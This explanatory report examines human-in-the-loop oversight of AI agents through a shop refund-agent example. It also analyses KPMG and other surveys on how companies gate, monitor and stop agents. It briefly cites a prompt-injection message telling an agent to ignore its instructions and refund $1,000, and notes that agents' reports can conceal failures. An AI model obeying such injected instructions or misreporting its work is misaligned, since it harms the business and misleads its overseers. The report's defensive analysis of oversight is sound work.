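# Human-in-the-loop oversight of AI agents, and the KPMG survey figure of 29%

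## What it means to keep a human in the loop

Human-in-the-loop oversight means that an automated process waits for a person's decision before it continues. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase to aviation, where the person in the loop prevents harm, to autonomous weapons, where that person authorises consequential actions, and to machine learning, where people's responses become training material. Companies and regulators now apply the phrase to AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal by taking a series of actions themselves, such as running code, sending messages or changing records.

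Definitions of a human in the loop vary. Mitchell and colleagues count anyone who gives feedback, validates output, makes decisions or labels data. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) argue for a narrower meaning, in which a person is in the loop only if the process cannot produce its result without that person. The narrower meaning is more useful for agents because it specifies what happens when nobody answers. Survey questions often use the term more loosely, which is one reason to be careful with figures like the 29% from surveys by KPMG, the accounting and consulting firm.

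### How an agent works

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, written for product teams, lists three components of an agent: a large language model that makes the decisions, tools that let the model read from other systems or change them, and instructions that tell it how to behave. Unlike a chatbot that answers one question and stops, an agent works in a loop. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes an agent that plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes the task or needs a person's input.

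Suppose an online shop lets an agent handle refunds. A customer writes that a $60 kettle arrived cracked. The agent reads the message and decides to look up the order. The order system returns the price, the delivery date and the card used. The agent reads that, opens the returns policy, finds that breakages within 30 days qualify, and calls the payment tool with an order number and an amount. The payment system confirms the refund. The agent reads the confirmation, writes to the customer and closes the case.

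The payment and the email changed something outside the agent, while looking up the order did not. Steps that make such changes are the agent's actions, and they are where mistakes start to cost money. The agent may enter $600 instead of $60, misread the policy, or pay twice because the first confirmation came late. The customer's message can also be an attack. OpenAI's guide gives the example of a message that tells the agent to ignore its earlier instructions and refund $1,000. Security researchers call this prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that the agent has to read.

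The shop can try to repair some of this by asking the customer to return the extra $540, though that takes staff time and may fail. If the money went to a fraudster who has since emptied the account, the payment was an irreversible action, meaning one whose effects nobody can reasonably undo.

### Five places for a person

The same refund agent, with the same model and tools, can run under close control or almost none. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that developers choose how far an agent works without its user, and that this choice is separate from how capable the agent is. Developers also choose where to put a human in the loop, not only whether to include one. According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), each position gives the person different information and imposes a different delay and workload. Five positions cover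 most cases.

A manager can set limits before the agent handles any case: no refund above $500, money only to the card that paid, one refund per order. The agent then works without waiting for the manager to review individual cases. These limits prevent the $600 kettle refund, the double payment and the $1,000 attack. They don't prevent a mistaken $60 refund, or a thousand of them, which the shop can only correct afterwards. Baum and Laux call this anticipatory control, and distinguish it from ordinary product design because the manager can inspect how the agent behaves and revise the limits. It suits processes that are too fast for people to correct, and Baum and Laux give the example of a car's emergency braking, whose sensitivity a person can adjust in advance. The weakness is that the manager must foresee what could go wrong, and Mitchell and colleagues observe that nobody can list every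 sequence of actions, or every failure, of a system built to be flexible.

Approving each action involves the person much more closely. A clerk sees the proposed payment, with its amount and order number, and later the proposed email. Each time, the agent waits until the clerk responds. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, a documentation page for its agent-building toolkit, describes how a developer can resume a paused run from its saved state, so the wait could last a minute or a weekend. The clerk can still prevent any error that is visible in a single action. Patterns are harder to see, because the tenth refund to one customer looks like the first unless the screen shows the other nine.

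*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates this form of control the strongest and the slowest, expects it to decay into rubber-stamping at high volume, and considers it impossible for an agent that works through a long task. One cause of rubber-stamping is approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes from being asked to approve many actions, nearly all of them harmless. To address this, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a mode in which the user reviews and edits the whole plan once, before the agent acts. This reduces interruptions and directs the user's attention to the strategy, but it hides the details. For example, a user could approve a sound refund plan, "check the order, apply the policy, pay the customer", and the agent could still add an extra zero to the payment.

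Most designs therefore require approval only for selected actions. The shop might let the agent pay refunds under $100 by itself but put larger ones behind an approval gate, a point where the agent must stop until a person allows the action. It might also add escalation, which passes a case to a person when a rule or threshold requires it or when the agent is uncertain. OpenAI suggests rating each tool as low, medium or high risk, based on whether it can change data, whether its effects are reversible, what account permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. It recommends involving a person in actions such as large refunds and order cancellations until the agent has proved reliable. It also recommends bringing in a person when the agent fails repeatedly, such as when it still cannot work out what a customer wants after several attempts.

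Here the clerk sees few cases, and the agent waits only for those. The clerk can prevent errors in these cases, but errors elsewhere can only be repaired afterward, so the choice of which cases need approval matters a great deal. Feng and colleagues doubt that an agent can reliably tell which of its actions are consequential. A fixed threshold avoids that problem, but if the agent pays a $300 claim in four parts of $75, the clerk never sees it. A trigger based on the agent's confidence misses errors the agent is confident about.

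With output validation, the agent works without pausing, and a person checks the finished result rather than each action that led to it. The clerk opens the closed case and reads the amount, the letter and the agent's summary. The clerk can still prevent an error if the result has not yet taken effect, and Baum and Laux make this the dividing line, rather than the time that has passed. The clerk can strike out the $600 if the shop holds the day's payments and letters until a clerk releases them at five o'clock, but can only ask for the money back if it left at noon.

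Mitchell and colleagues argue that reviewing outputs alone does not reliably catch an agent's errors, and note that agents' reports can conceal failures. A report of "Refunded in line with policy" reads the same whether or not the agent opened the policy. The term "output validation" also does not always imply human review. In OpenAI's guide, it means automated checks that a response fits the company's brand values.

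Finally, a supervisor can watch the agent work and keep the power to stop it. The supervisor sees a stream of payments or a dashboard of totals while the agent acts without waiting. If the supervisor notices a problem after forty wrong refunds, stopping the agent prevents only later ones. If an error happens only once, the supervisor will usually notice too late to prevent it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that this kind of oversight also needs a signal that distinguishes a bad action from a merely unusual one. A surge of refunds, for example, might come from a fault in the agent or a bad batch of kettles. In the most autonomous design that Feng and colleagues describe, the user's only means of control are activity logs and an emergency off-switch.

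This last arrangement is called human-on-the-loop, because the agent proceeds by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Baum and Laux compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. In practice, the difference shows when the person doesn't respond. Suppose the shop holds every refund for ten minutes and shows it to a clerk, who has gone to lunch. If the clerk must approve the refund, the customer gets no money until she returns, but if she may only veto it, the money goes out after ten minutes. Her screen could look almost identical in both cases. Baum and Laux point out that an older scale of automation levels treats these as neighbouring steps, although the person's role differs in kind between them.

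A shop can, and probably should, use several positions at once. It could set limits for every refund, have a supervisor monitor refunds as they go through, and require approval for those above $100 or for customers it considers vulnerable. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends roughly this kind of layering by stakes. The people in these positions also need a way to communicate with one another. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes overseers who detect a risk they cannot reduce themselves and pass it to someone who can, such as the developer. A clerk who keeps rejecting the same wrong refund, for example, has found a fault in the agent that further rejections will not fix.

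### What a reviewer needs

The clerk's position gives her a chance to stop a bad refund, but she may be unable to use it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that overseers are effective only if they have the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own conduct and attention, and the intention to reduce risk. In the refund office, these amount to fairly ordinary working conditions.

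A reviewer who sees only "Refund $60: approve or reject?" has nothing to check. She needs the order, the customer's photograph, the policy and the record of earlier refunds. She needs them from the shop's own systems, because the agent's summary may contain the error she is looking for. Mitchell and colleagues write that the arrangement works only if the person "can independently see into the loop".

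According to Sterz and colleagues, an overseer with only a few seconds per case cannot learn enough to judge it, and if the option to override disappears almost at once, she cannot use it even when she knows the answer. More time does not always help. Their example is overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, which could be so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders.

Competence here means knowing the returns policy and what a fraudulent claim looks like. That knowledge fades when the agent does all the work. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation, because a better automated system leaves its operator less prepared to take over. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers regularly do the underlying task without AI.

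A reviewer's authority to refuse depends partly on what happens to her when she does. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must file a report whenever they override a system may let a doubtful output through because they fear they cannot explain their decision. A target for cases closed per hour also discourages refusal. Mitchell and colleagues would remove such targets and would not let anyone who benefits from approval do the reviewing.

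The overseer also needs a real alternative to approval. Sterz and colleagues call choices that only seem to make a difference "pseudo-options", such as pressing a stop button that does not work or intervening in a workplace that ignores the overseer. If the clerk's rejection sends the case back to the same agent, which proposes the same payment, she can only clear her queue by approving it. She needs other options, such as passing the case to a colleague who handles claims by hand, offering a partial refund, or requesting another photograph. Switching off all refunds for the afternoon is also a real option, but she is unlikely to use it over a claim for one kettle.

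Even a well-placed reviewer is subject to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when other evidence shows it is wrong. Sterz and colleagues note that the bias is most likely with a system that usually works well, since it is then rational for people to turn their attention elsewhere. One countermeasure, which both they and Mitchell and colleagues discuss, is to have the reviewer decide before seeing the machine's recommendation. The shop then saves much less labour than it hoped. Experiments are needed to find out how many errors reviewers catch in practice.

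### Law, company policy and software

A rule that a person must approve an agent's actions can be written into a statute, a staff handbook or the agent's code, but only the code stops the agent without anyone having to enforce it.

A law binds organisations through regulators, courts and the fear of both. If the shop ignores the law, the agent still pays the refund, and any penalty comes later. A company policy binds employees in much the same way. The shop can also copy its policy into the agent's instructions. Anthropic gives the example of an agent instructed never to submit an expense claim without the user's confirmation. Such an instruction makes the right behaviour more likely, but the model still has to interpret and follow it, and prompt injection is an attempt to make the model follow a different one.

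A gate in software, by contrast, pauses the run until a person approves or rejects the step. OpenAI's developer documentation shows this as a setting on a tool for cancelling orders. The model can still decide that an order needs cancelling, but it can't cancel the order without approval. The shop could put the same setting on its refund tool. A persuasive attacker might convince the model that a $1,000 refund is due, but the payment would still need the clerk's approval.

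Only tools with the approval setting turned on require human approval. If the refund agent can also issue store credit or write directly to the payments database, each of those actions needs its own approval requirement. Handing work to a second agent doesn't bypass approval in OpenAI's toolkit, where a tool that requires approval pauses the whole run even when another agent calls it. By default, the toolkit runs automated checks alongside the agent to save time, so a developer who wants the agent to wait for the result has to choose that option.

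The software also cannot detect whether an approval was considered or reflexive. Baum and Laux hold that someone who must click "approve" on every decision, and does so without judgment, is in the loop but is not overseeing anything. The code can block a refund until someone with the right login releases it, but the shop's managers have to make sure that this person has the order, the policy and enough time to read them. A law or a company policy can require the managers to do this.

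## KPMG's surveys and the figure of 29%

Every quarter KPMG asks executives at large companies how they use and control AI agents. A figure of 29% is attributed to KPMG as the share of organisations that require human oversight of their agents, but its source has not been found. Since early 2025 KPMG has reported on oversight in about six wordings. The known results range from 22% to 63%, and none of them is 29%.

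KPMG runs two series of AI surveys. The AI Quarterly Pulse Survey covers US companies with annual revenue of $1 billion or more, and KPMG publishes the results as a slide deck, along with summaries and blog posts. The Global AI Pulse began in the first quarter of 2026, covers 20 countries and territories, and includes smaller companies.

### Tracing the figure

Neither of KPMG's global reports from the first half of 2026 gives 29% as the share of organisations that require oversight. The first edition of *Global AI Pulse* (2026) surveyed 2,110 senior executives online between 19 February and 17 March, mostly about strategy, spending, risks and the jobs they give to agents. The second-quarter edition of *Global AI Pulse* (2026) surveyed 2,145 leaders between 28 April and 25 May. KPMG asked this second group about accountability and human intervention, but not whether their companies require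 a person's approval.

The US decks for the same two quarters do include an answer about oversight, chosen by 57% and 52% of respondents respectively. KPMG reports in its September 2026 summary of the third-quarter US survey that 49% of organisations have defined high-risk scenarios in which AI may not decide by itself. Trade press coverage of that quarter's global survey focused on accountability. According to The Datatech Times (2026), 54% of organisations worldwide, and 64% of those in the UK, make their top executives accountable for AI.

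The number 29 does turn up in KPMG's 2026 results, attached to other things:

- In the global survey for the second quarter, 29% of organisations named a particular top executive as ultimately accountable for business decisions that use AI.
- In the same survey, 29% reported difficulty in understanding and controlling what AI costs to run as it grows.
- In KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2026) for the second quarter, 29% of US leaders said that they override an AI output when it exceeds a predefined risk threshold. The same share override it when their business judgment differs from the AI's recommendation.
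- In that US survey, 29% of companies were scaling agents across several functions, down from 33% a quarter earlier.
- In the global survey for the first quarter, 29% of agent-using companies in retail, in financial services and in life sciences had agents that detect problems across departments and escalate them.

The risk threshold is the easiest of these to mistake for the missing figure. A shop that overrides its refund agent whenever a payment exceeds $500 would count toward that 29%. But respondents could name several triggers, and more of them named a conflict with law or regulation (47%) or a low confidence or quality score (43%). KPMG asked what prompts an override, which a company could answer without requiring anyone to look at the agent's work.

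In KPMG's survey results on oversight, the figures closest to 29% are 22% and 25%, both from the first half of 2025. These are the shares of respondents who said people validate what an agent produces, and that share has been at least 42% since.

The 29% could still be accurate. KPMG issues separate reports on banks, on asset managers and private equity firms, and on technology companies, and its full results contain more answers than its summaries. A figure for one industry could easily differ from the headline figure. But anyone who quotes the 29% should be able to give the survey's edition, dates, number of respondents and exact question, and say whether respondents could choose more than one answer. Without those details, the number doesn't support any particular statement about oversight.

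### What US leaders told KPMG

In the third quarter of 2025, KPMG asked US leaders to choose from a list of ways to reduce the risks of agents. The share who said their company was "not yet comfortable with autonomous agents" and would require human-in-the-loop oversight rose to 61%, from 45% a quarter before. The share who did not allow agents to access sensitive data without human oversight rose from 45% to 63%. The share who chose having a person validate outputs without overseeing each action rose from 25% to 42%.

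The 61% and the 63% add up to 124%, so respondents could choose several answers, and at least 24% chose both. Adding up a column in the table below therefore does not give the share of companies with oversight. Each wording has its own row, and a dash marks a quarter with no available figure.

| Answer | Q1 2025 | Q2 2025 | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
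| Not yet comfortable with autonomous agents; will require a human in the loop | – | 45% | 61% | – | – | – | – |
| A person validates outputs but does not oversee each action | – | 25% | 42% | – | 57% | 52% | – |
| Require human validation of agents' outputs (KPMG's blog) | 22% | – | – | – | 63% | – | – |
| No access to sensitive data without human oversight | – | 45% | 63% | 60% | – | – | – |
| Human-in-the-loop controls across high-risk workflows | – | – | – | nearly half | – | – | – |
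| Defined high-risk cases in which agents may not act or decide alone | – | – | – | – | 43% | – | 49% |

The first answer combines being uneasy about agents with requiring approval, and a company may do one without the other. A company that is comfortable with agents but still requires approval has no good reason to choose this answer, and neither does an uneasy company that has decided not to use agents. A rise from 45% to 61% could mean that more companies were insisting on oversight, that more were uneasy, or both.

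Rahsaan Shears, a principal at KPMG, told Fortune (2025) that the "fear factor" had gone by that same quarter as more people worked with the tools, and that "cognitive fatigue" had replaced it. Shears was describing people's approach to the technology in general, while the survey recorded what executives said about their companies. Still, a 16-point rise in discomfort would be odd in the quarter when fear disappeared, so perhaps many executives chose the answer for its second half.

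The second row is output validation. At the refund shop, this means a clerk reads closed cases, and KPMG's wording makes explicit that she does not approve each payment. She can prevent a wrong refund only if she reads the case before the money leaves, and KPMG's answer doesn't specify whether she does. KPMG calls the arrangement human-in-the-loop either way, but under the narrower definition that Baum and Laux prefer, she is in the loop only if nothing takes effect until she has signed off.

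By 2026 this was the most popular approach on KPMG's list, and it remained so for a second consecutive quarter. So the form of "human-in-the-loop" that US leaders most often chose is one in which nobody oversees every action. Press coverage can make this unclear. The trade publication Cybersecurity Dive reported that nearly 60% of businesses planned to have employees validate each of their agents' outputs, which a reader could easily take to mean that a person checks everything an agent does.

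KPMG found that the share of companies limiting agents' access to sensitive data fell only slightly in the fourth quarter of 2025, to 60%. These limits restrict what an agent can see, which helps against both mistakes and prompt injection. But they apply to access "without human oversight", and a company could give the same answer whether a clerk unlocks a customer's card details each time or a manager approved the agent's access once and a colleague now reads the logs.

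The bans on autonomous decisions in high-risk cases are firmer, since they specify something the agent may not do. The 43% for the first quarter of 2026 comes from Cybersecurity Dive's account, which refers to agents acting autonomously, while KPMG's 49% for the third quarter refers to autonomous decision-making. The two figures probably reflect the same survey answer. A company can still qualify by defining very few high-risk cases. A retailer whose only ban is on agents dismissing staff counts toward the 49%, as does a bank that keeps agents out of all lending decisions.

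### Two percentages for the same quarter

KPMG has published two different figures for what appears to be the same measure in the first quarter of 2026. Its deck for that quarter (KPMG, 2026) gives 57% for the approach in which a person validates outputs. A KPMG blog post reports that 63% now require human validation of agents' outputs, up from 22% a year earlier.

Sampling error cannot explain the gap, because both numbers are supposed to come from the same survey. KPMG may have counted a different group for the blog, such as only the companies that had deployed agents, or drawn on a second question, or somebody may have made a mistake. In the same list of evidence, the blog credits Fortune for results from KPMG's own survey, which suggests that its writer worked at least partly from press coverage. The numbers would also be easy to mix up, because 63% is also the share that restricted access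 to sensitive data in the third quarter of 2025, and 57% is also the share of leaders who, in another KPMG post about that quarter, expect people to manage and direct agents.

The deck's 57% is the safer figure, though none of these coincidences settles the matter. It fits Cybersecurity Dive's "nearly 60%", and KPMG used the same wording a quarter later, when it got 52%. The 22% for early 2025 fits well with the 25% in the following quarter, so the share more than doubled within a year whichever figure is right.

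### How much weight the percentages can bear

The US surveys are small. KPMG questioned 130 leaders in the third and fourth quarters of 2025, and 204 in the second quarter of 2026. For a random sample of *n* people in which a share *p* give some answer, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

With 130 respondents, the 95% margin of error for a result of 29% is 1.96 × √(0.29 × 0.71 / 130), or about 8 percentage points. The result would then be compatible with a true share from 21% to 37%. With 204 respondents, the margin is about 6 points, and the range is 23% to 35%. If the figure came from 50 respondents in a single industry, the margin would be nearly 13 points. In a sample the size of the global one, it would be 2 points.

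Changes between quarters are even less certain, because both numbers have a margin of error. If KPMG questioned 130 people each time, the rise from 45% to 61% exceeds the 12 points or so that chance could easily produce, and the rise from 25% to 42% exceeds the equivalent 11 points. With 204 respondents in each later quarter, chance could easily produce a change of about 10 points. The fall from 57% to 52% and the rise from 43% to 49% in bans on high-risk decisions are both well below that, so they do not show that oversight is getting looser or stricter.

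These margins assume random samples, but KPMG does not describe random selection. For the global survey, it describes online questionnaires for leaders of a certain rank at companies above a certain size. Executives who agree to answer questions about AI may well be keener on it than those who decline. The calculated margin is therefore a minimum, and a larger sample would not remove this kind of error.

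The makeup of the samples also changes. Between the first and second quarters of 2026, KPMG lowered the minimum revenue for its global survey from $100 million to $50 million, yet it compares the two quarters directly. In the US series, the share of employees who resist agents, according to their leaders, rose from 5% to 20% in one quarter. The share of companies developing or implementing multi-agent systems stayed at 6% for two quarters and then rose to 25%. Chance alone would not produce jumps that large in random samples of about 200. Companies may really have changed that fast, but different kinds of companies may have answered, or people may have understood the questions differently. The oversight answers come from the same surveys, so the same caution applies to them.

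KPMG's summary for the third quarter of 2026 describes one figure in two ways. It first gives 62% as the share of executives who report deploying agents, then, further down the page, as the share of organisations that are "building, testing, or deploying" them. A company with one agent in a test environment fits only the second description. A similar change in wording could completely change the meaning of a percentage about human oversight, where a few words separate approving every payment from reading a summary afterwards.

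The survey answers may also describe plans rather than current practice. In 2025, respondents said they "will require" oversight. The 52% from the second quarter of 2026 describes how companies intend to reduce risk over the next 6 to 12 months. Cybersecurity Dive reported the previous quarter's result as a plan, which is probably right, whereas KPMG's blog says companies "now require" validation. In the second quarter of 2026, only 53% of the US companies had deployed agents, and another 35% were running pilots. Nearly half of the respondents therefore had no deployed agent to oversee, and some of them may have been describing what they would do once they had one.

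KPMG's percentages come from executives' answers, even when they concern current practice, and not from inspecting systems or counting how often reviewers reject anything. A finance chief who has read the company's AI policy can honestly say that people validate the agents' work without knowing whether the payment software holds a payment until someone approves it. The percentages are therefore better evidence of what large companies consider a respectable answer than of what happens when an agent tries to send money.

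KPMG also has a business interest in the subject. Its second global report ends with an offer to help clients build governance, responsible AI and controls into their operations from the start, and its first report advertises ready-made KPMG agents. The firm profits if companies deploy agents and if they worry about controlling them. That is no reason to suspect it of inventing numbers, and its interest doesn't favour either a high or a low figure for oversight. KPMG can use a high figure to persuade a client that its competitors already have controls, or a low one to persuade it that there is a gap to fill.

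The interest is more likely to affect which questions KPMG asks and how it presents the answers. For example, KPMG stresses that organisations with clear accountability for AI are more than three times as likely to report an established return on their investment (14% against 4%). The same executives rated both their accountability and their returns, so optimistic executives could have overrated both. Generally better-run companies might also do well on both. KPMG concedes that accountability alone does not create value, though it calls governance "the foundation of AI at scale" in the chapter's title.

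### Reviewers without clear instructions

KPMG's most informative result may be about how clear companies are on "where humans are expected to override, review, or correct AI outputs", rather than how many have human-in-the-loop policies. In its global survey for the second quarter of 2026, only 35% called these expectations very clear or well managed, 40% called them somewhat clear, and about a quarter said they were unclear, had gaps or had not been addressed. The answers were almost the same on how easily staff can pause or intervene in AI-driven decisions.

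With 2,145 respondents, random error is a minor concern, but self-reporting is still a problem. The true picture is probably worse than the survey suggests, since executives have little reason to exaggerate their own confusion. The question is also more specific than KPMG's broader ones, and specific questions seem to produce more modest answers. In the first quarter, 64% to 68% of organisations in each world region agreed that they had the capabilities and governance to manage AI's risks as it scales. Three months later, only about half as many said it was very clear where a person should step in.

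The difference matters to the clerk in the refund office. Her company may have a policy that "a human validates the agent's outputs" without telling her whether to check every case or a sample, which refunds to question, or what to do when she disagrees with the agent. In the US survey for the same quarter, 33% of leaders said that overrides happen case by case without formal criteria. Some discretion is sensible, since nobody can write a rule for every refund. But without any rule, two clerks may treat the same refund differently, and the shop will struggle to find out which was right.

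Companies also doubt whether their people have the skills to oversee agents. Among the US leaders, 43% named human oversight skills, which KPMG explains as judgment and escalation skills, as one of the biggest challenges in deploying agents. Only data readiness and access ranked higher, at 58%, while system complexity and gaps in technical skills followed at 38% and 37%. The same group most often planned to rely on people to validate outputs. A company could have a validation policy but lack people who can carry it out well, though KPMG does not report how many leaders gave both answers.

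### What 29% could mean

In the refund shop, one clerk approves payments above $100, another releases the day's smaller refunds at five o'clock, and the agent cannot see card numbers unless a person unlocks them. The shop would answer no if KPMG asked whether a person approves every action, but yes if KPMG asked whether a person validates outputs or whether agents need human oversight to reach sensitive data. The same shop could therefore end up in the 29% or in the other 71%, depending on the question.

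The evidence is consistent with 29% being the share of companies in which a person approves each action. That standard is demanding, and the most popular answer in KPMG's recent US surveys explicitly describes less strict oversight. A low figure would therefore be unsurprising, though no known KPMG result confirms it. The other 71% would then include companies that require approval only for large payments, check finished work or watch agents as they run.

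The 29% could also be the share of respondents who picked one answer from a list that allowed several. In that case, many of the other 71% may have picked a different answer. Or the figure could cover a single industry or country, and the smaller sample would give it a larger margin of error.

The 29% might even come from a later survey that again offered the answer about not yet being comfortable with autonomous agents. A drop from 61% to 29% would be too large for sampling error, but companies need not have removed their controls. A company that had grown comfortable with its agents would stop choosing that answer, even if it kept every approval gate. Confidence did rise, with 73% of US leaders confident in the third quarter of 2026 that they could manage AI's risks at scale, up from 57% a quarter earlier.

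The evidence does not support the reading that only 29% of large companies have any human oversight, planned or in place, and that 71% have none. In the second quarter of 2026, 52% of US leaders chose output validation, so at most 48% could have had no form of oversight. Globally, 75% said it was at least somewhat clear where people should review, override or correct AI outputs, which would make little sense if 71% expected no one to do so. These answers may well exaggerate what happens in practice, but a 29% figure from the same kind of survey would have the same weakness and could not show what the other 71% do.

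Subtracting a figure like this from 100% can easily mislead, as one of KPMG's unrelated 29% figures shows. In that case, 29% of organisations named a particular top executive as accountable for AI-informed decisions, and most of the other 71% named other people or groups. Another 24% named the chief executive or the executive committee, and most of the rest named a business unit leader, a central committee or several people together. Only 3% said that accountability was unclear or that nobody had formally defined it.

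## Other surveys of what organisations let agents do alone

Several other firms polled companies about their agents in 2026, but they asked about different things. Some questions were about what an agent may do by itself, while others were about company policy or about working controls that would catch a bad action. Figures that seem to conflict can therefore all be accurate. In one survey, 62% of organisations said that people check most or all of their agents, yet only 6% met the pollster's standard for controlling them. In a smaller US poll, 85% of the companies using agents said that some systems run without anyone involved in real time.

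*The state of AI in 2026*, the annual survey by the consulting firm McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 40% of respondents from organisations with over $1 billion in revenue were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Its main findings concern adoption, cost and returns rather than who checks the agents' work.

### What agents may do without asking

The accounting and consulting firm EY and the research firm Oxford Economics asked leaders directly about permission. EY announced the results in December, in *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026). According to GameBusiness.jp's *AIエージェントの問題やニアミス、99％の組織が経験* (2026), the survey covered 1,754 top executives and senior government officials in 25 countries between 17 July and 19 August. All had some responsibility for AI and worked at organisations that already used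 agents. The minimum revenue or budget was $250 million, or $1 billion in large markets such as the United States and Japan.

Of these organisations, 83% used agents for internal work such as summarising documents, and 60% used them with customers. Only 41% let agents make or approve material business decisions, for example in hiring or procurement, and fewer let them start financial transactions (21%) or conclude contracts (19%). The 41% figure covers only material decisions. In a survey for the software company SAS, nearly 90% of 2,700 decision-makers said agents play some decision-making role, according to Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026).

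An agent that is allowed to start a transaction may still need a person to approve it. The refund shop belongs in the 21% because its agent starts every refund, even though a clerk must release any payment above $100. EY also asked about transactions without prior human approval. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) reports that 54% of the organisations that met EY's control standard were willing to allow them, compared with 33% of the rest, which works out at about 34% overall. So more leaders would accept transactions without prior approval than currently let agents start any transaction.

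The technology news site VentureBeat asked about a narrower permission, whether agents may change live software without human review. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports the results for organisations that deploy autonomous agents. The share that either allowed some unreviewed changes based on automated checks or were preparing to do so within a year fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. In August, 32% already allowed them for specific low-risk agents or changes, and 24% were still working towards it. Another 42% expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future, up from 20% in July.

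The August survey had 140 respondents. Since 16% worked at organisations without autonomous agents, the 56% figure is based on about 118 people and has a margin of error of 9 percentage points. Chance alone would still be unlikely to produce a 19-point fall in random samples, even if July's survey reached only 50 people at organisations with agents.

But two surveys a month apart are not enough to show a trend, and these samples were not random. VentureBeat questioned separate groups of readers and panel members who chose to take part. The August group included more people with the final say over AI purchases (53%, against 44%). Plumb points out that the share also fell among those buyers, from 88% to 61%, and concludes that the changed mix does not explain the fall. But that comparison accounts for only one difference between the groups. Over the same month, reported use of OpenAI's own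 evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59%, and large companies rarely adopt software that quickly. It seems more likely that the two surveys reached different kinds of company.

The respondents had reason to be cautious. Of those whose organisations test AI before release, 61% said that in the previous 12 months an agent or AI feature had passed the tests and then caused a failure that affected customers.

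The research firm Vanson Bourne asked 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in revenue a broader question. Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, reports that 54% to 59%, depending on the type of AI, said their teams' systems either act within set rules without routine review or complete whole processes without human approval. That answer covers both a refund agent that pays up to $100 by itself and one that settles every claim of any size. The types of AI also included prediction software and older process automation, so the figures do not describe agents in particular.

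### What happens in practice

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, asked people about their own work rather than their company's rules. *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026) describes the sample as 1,100 developers and other technology workers in 177 countries. Some 59% used agents at work, up from 31% a year earlier. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot.

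A copy of the chart on traeai gives the question as "do you currently allow AI agents to complete tasks without your intervention?" Of the respondents, 36% answered "never", meaning that they review all output before an agent changes anything or opens a file, and 24% answered "rarely", meaning that they review most of the work and stop often to do so. These add up to 60%, and rounding cannot explain the difference from the 63% in Stack Overflow's headline. Stack Overflow may have counted a different group for that figure.

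Of the results here, that 36% comes closest to measuring approval of every action. It counts individuals rather than organisations, so it is weak evidence of how many companies require such approval. It does suggest that only a minority approve everything, even among people who mostly watch their agents closely. Our World in Data notes that respondents to Stack Overflow's annual survey choose to take part and that frequent users of the site are more likely to see it. This smaller survey probably has the same biases.

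Salivio also reports that 60% of respondents said agents cannot make system changes without approval. This restriction is an approval gate only if software enforces it, not if it is just written in the agent's instructions.

Large US companies reported what sounds like much looser oversight. In September, EY (2026) announced a survey of senior AI executives under a headline about autonomous AI outpacing oversight. EconoTimes gives figures from what appears to be the same survey, of 202 decision-makers at listed companies with at least $1 billion in revenue. Of the 91% that used agents, 85% said some systems worked without real-time human involvement.

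The word "some" makes this condition easy to meet, since one agent that sorts email overnight is enough. The word "real-time" makes it easier still, because a company counts towards the 85% even if it validates output strictly, for example by holding every letter an agent writes overnight until a clerk has read it.

### Stopping, noticing and reversing

In EY's global survey, 65% said they could stop an agent or withdraw its access immediately. EY observed that this ability is of little use if nobody knows when to use it, and 44% could stop an agent but had no means of detecting that it was out of control before it did damage.

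EY therefore set a stricter standard, which it calls an "agentic chain of control". GameBusiness.jp lists the conditions, and the number of organisations shrinks with each one:

- An organisation must constantly monitor most or all of its agents and be able to export a log of what each one did. Only 26% met this condition.
- It must also be able to detect a runaway agent before the agent causes financial or operational harm, which reduced the share to 11%.
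- Finally, it must have a set procedure for stopping and reversing wrong actions. That left 6%, or 105 organisations.

The 6% is low partly because an organisation has to meet every condition at once. A company that monitors its agents well but has no written procedure for reversing a payment falls in the other 94%. Deloitte, another large consulting firm, also combined several conditions in one measure. According to GRC Report's *Deloitte Survey Finds Enterprises Charging Ahead With AI Agents*, 21% of 3,235 leaders said they had a mature governance model for agents, which Deloitte links to real-time monitoring, audit trails and clear rules on which decisions need human approval.

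EY's standard also doesn't require approval before an action, and approval alone isn't enough to meet it. A shop could let its agent pay refunds without asking and still pass, provided it notices and reverses mistakes. The organisations that passed were more likely to let agents start financial transactions (39%, against 20% of the rest). So the 6% measures something closer to human-on-the-loop than human-in-the-loop oversight.

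It is less certain whether these controls work. EY found that organisations with all of them had problems and near misses about as often as the others. Among organisations that reported wrong actions by agents, 77% of those with all the controls said they had blocked every one before it took effect, compared with 62% of the rest. If the 105 organisations with all the controls reported wrong actions at the same rate as everyone else, the 77% is based on about 72 organisations. The 15-point gap is still somewhat larger than chance would easily produce. EY cautions that it shows a correlation, and that organisations already doing well may invest more in controls.

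Of the 1,204 respondents to EY's survey who reported wrong actions, 37% said at least one had taken effect and needed correcting. The survey's most quoted result, that 99% of organisations had at least one problem or near miss in a year, is less informative. EY did not measure how serious the problems were, and a company that watches its agents closely will notice more of them.

### One company, several answers

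The table sorts the main results by what each question was about.

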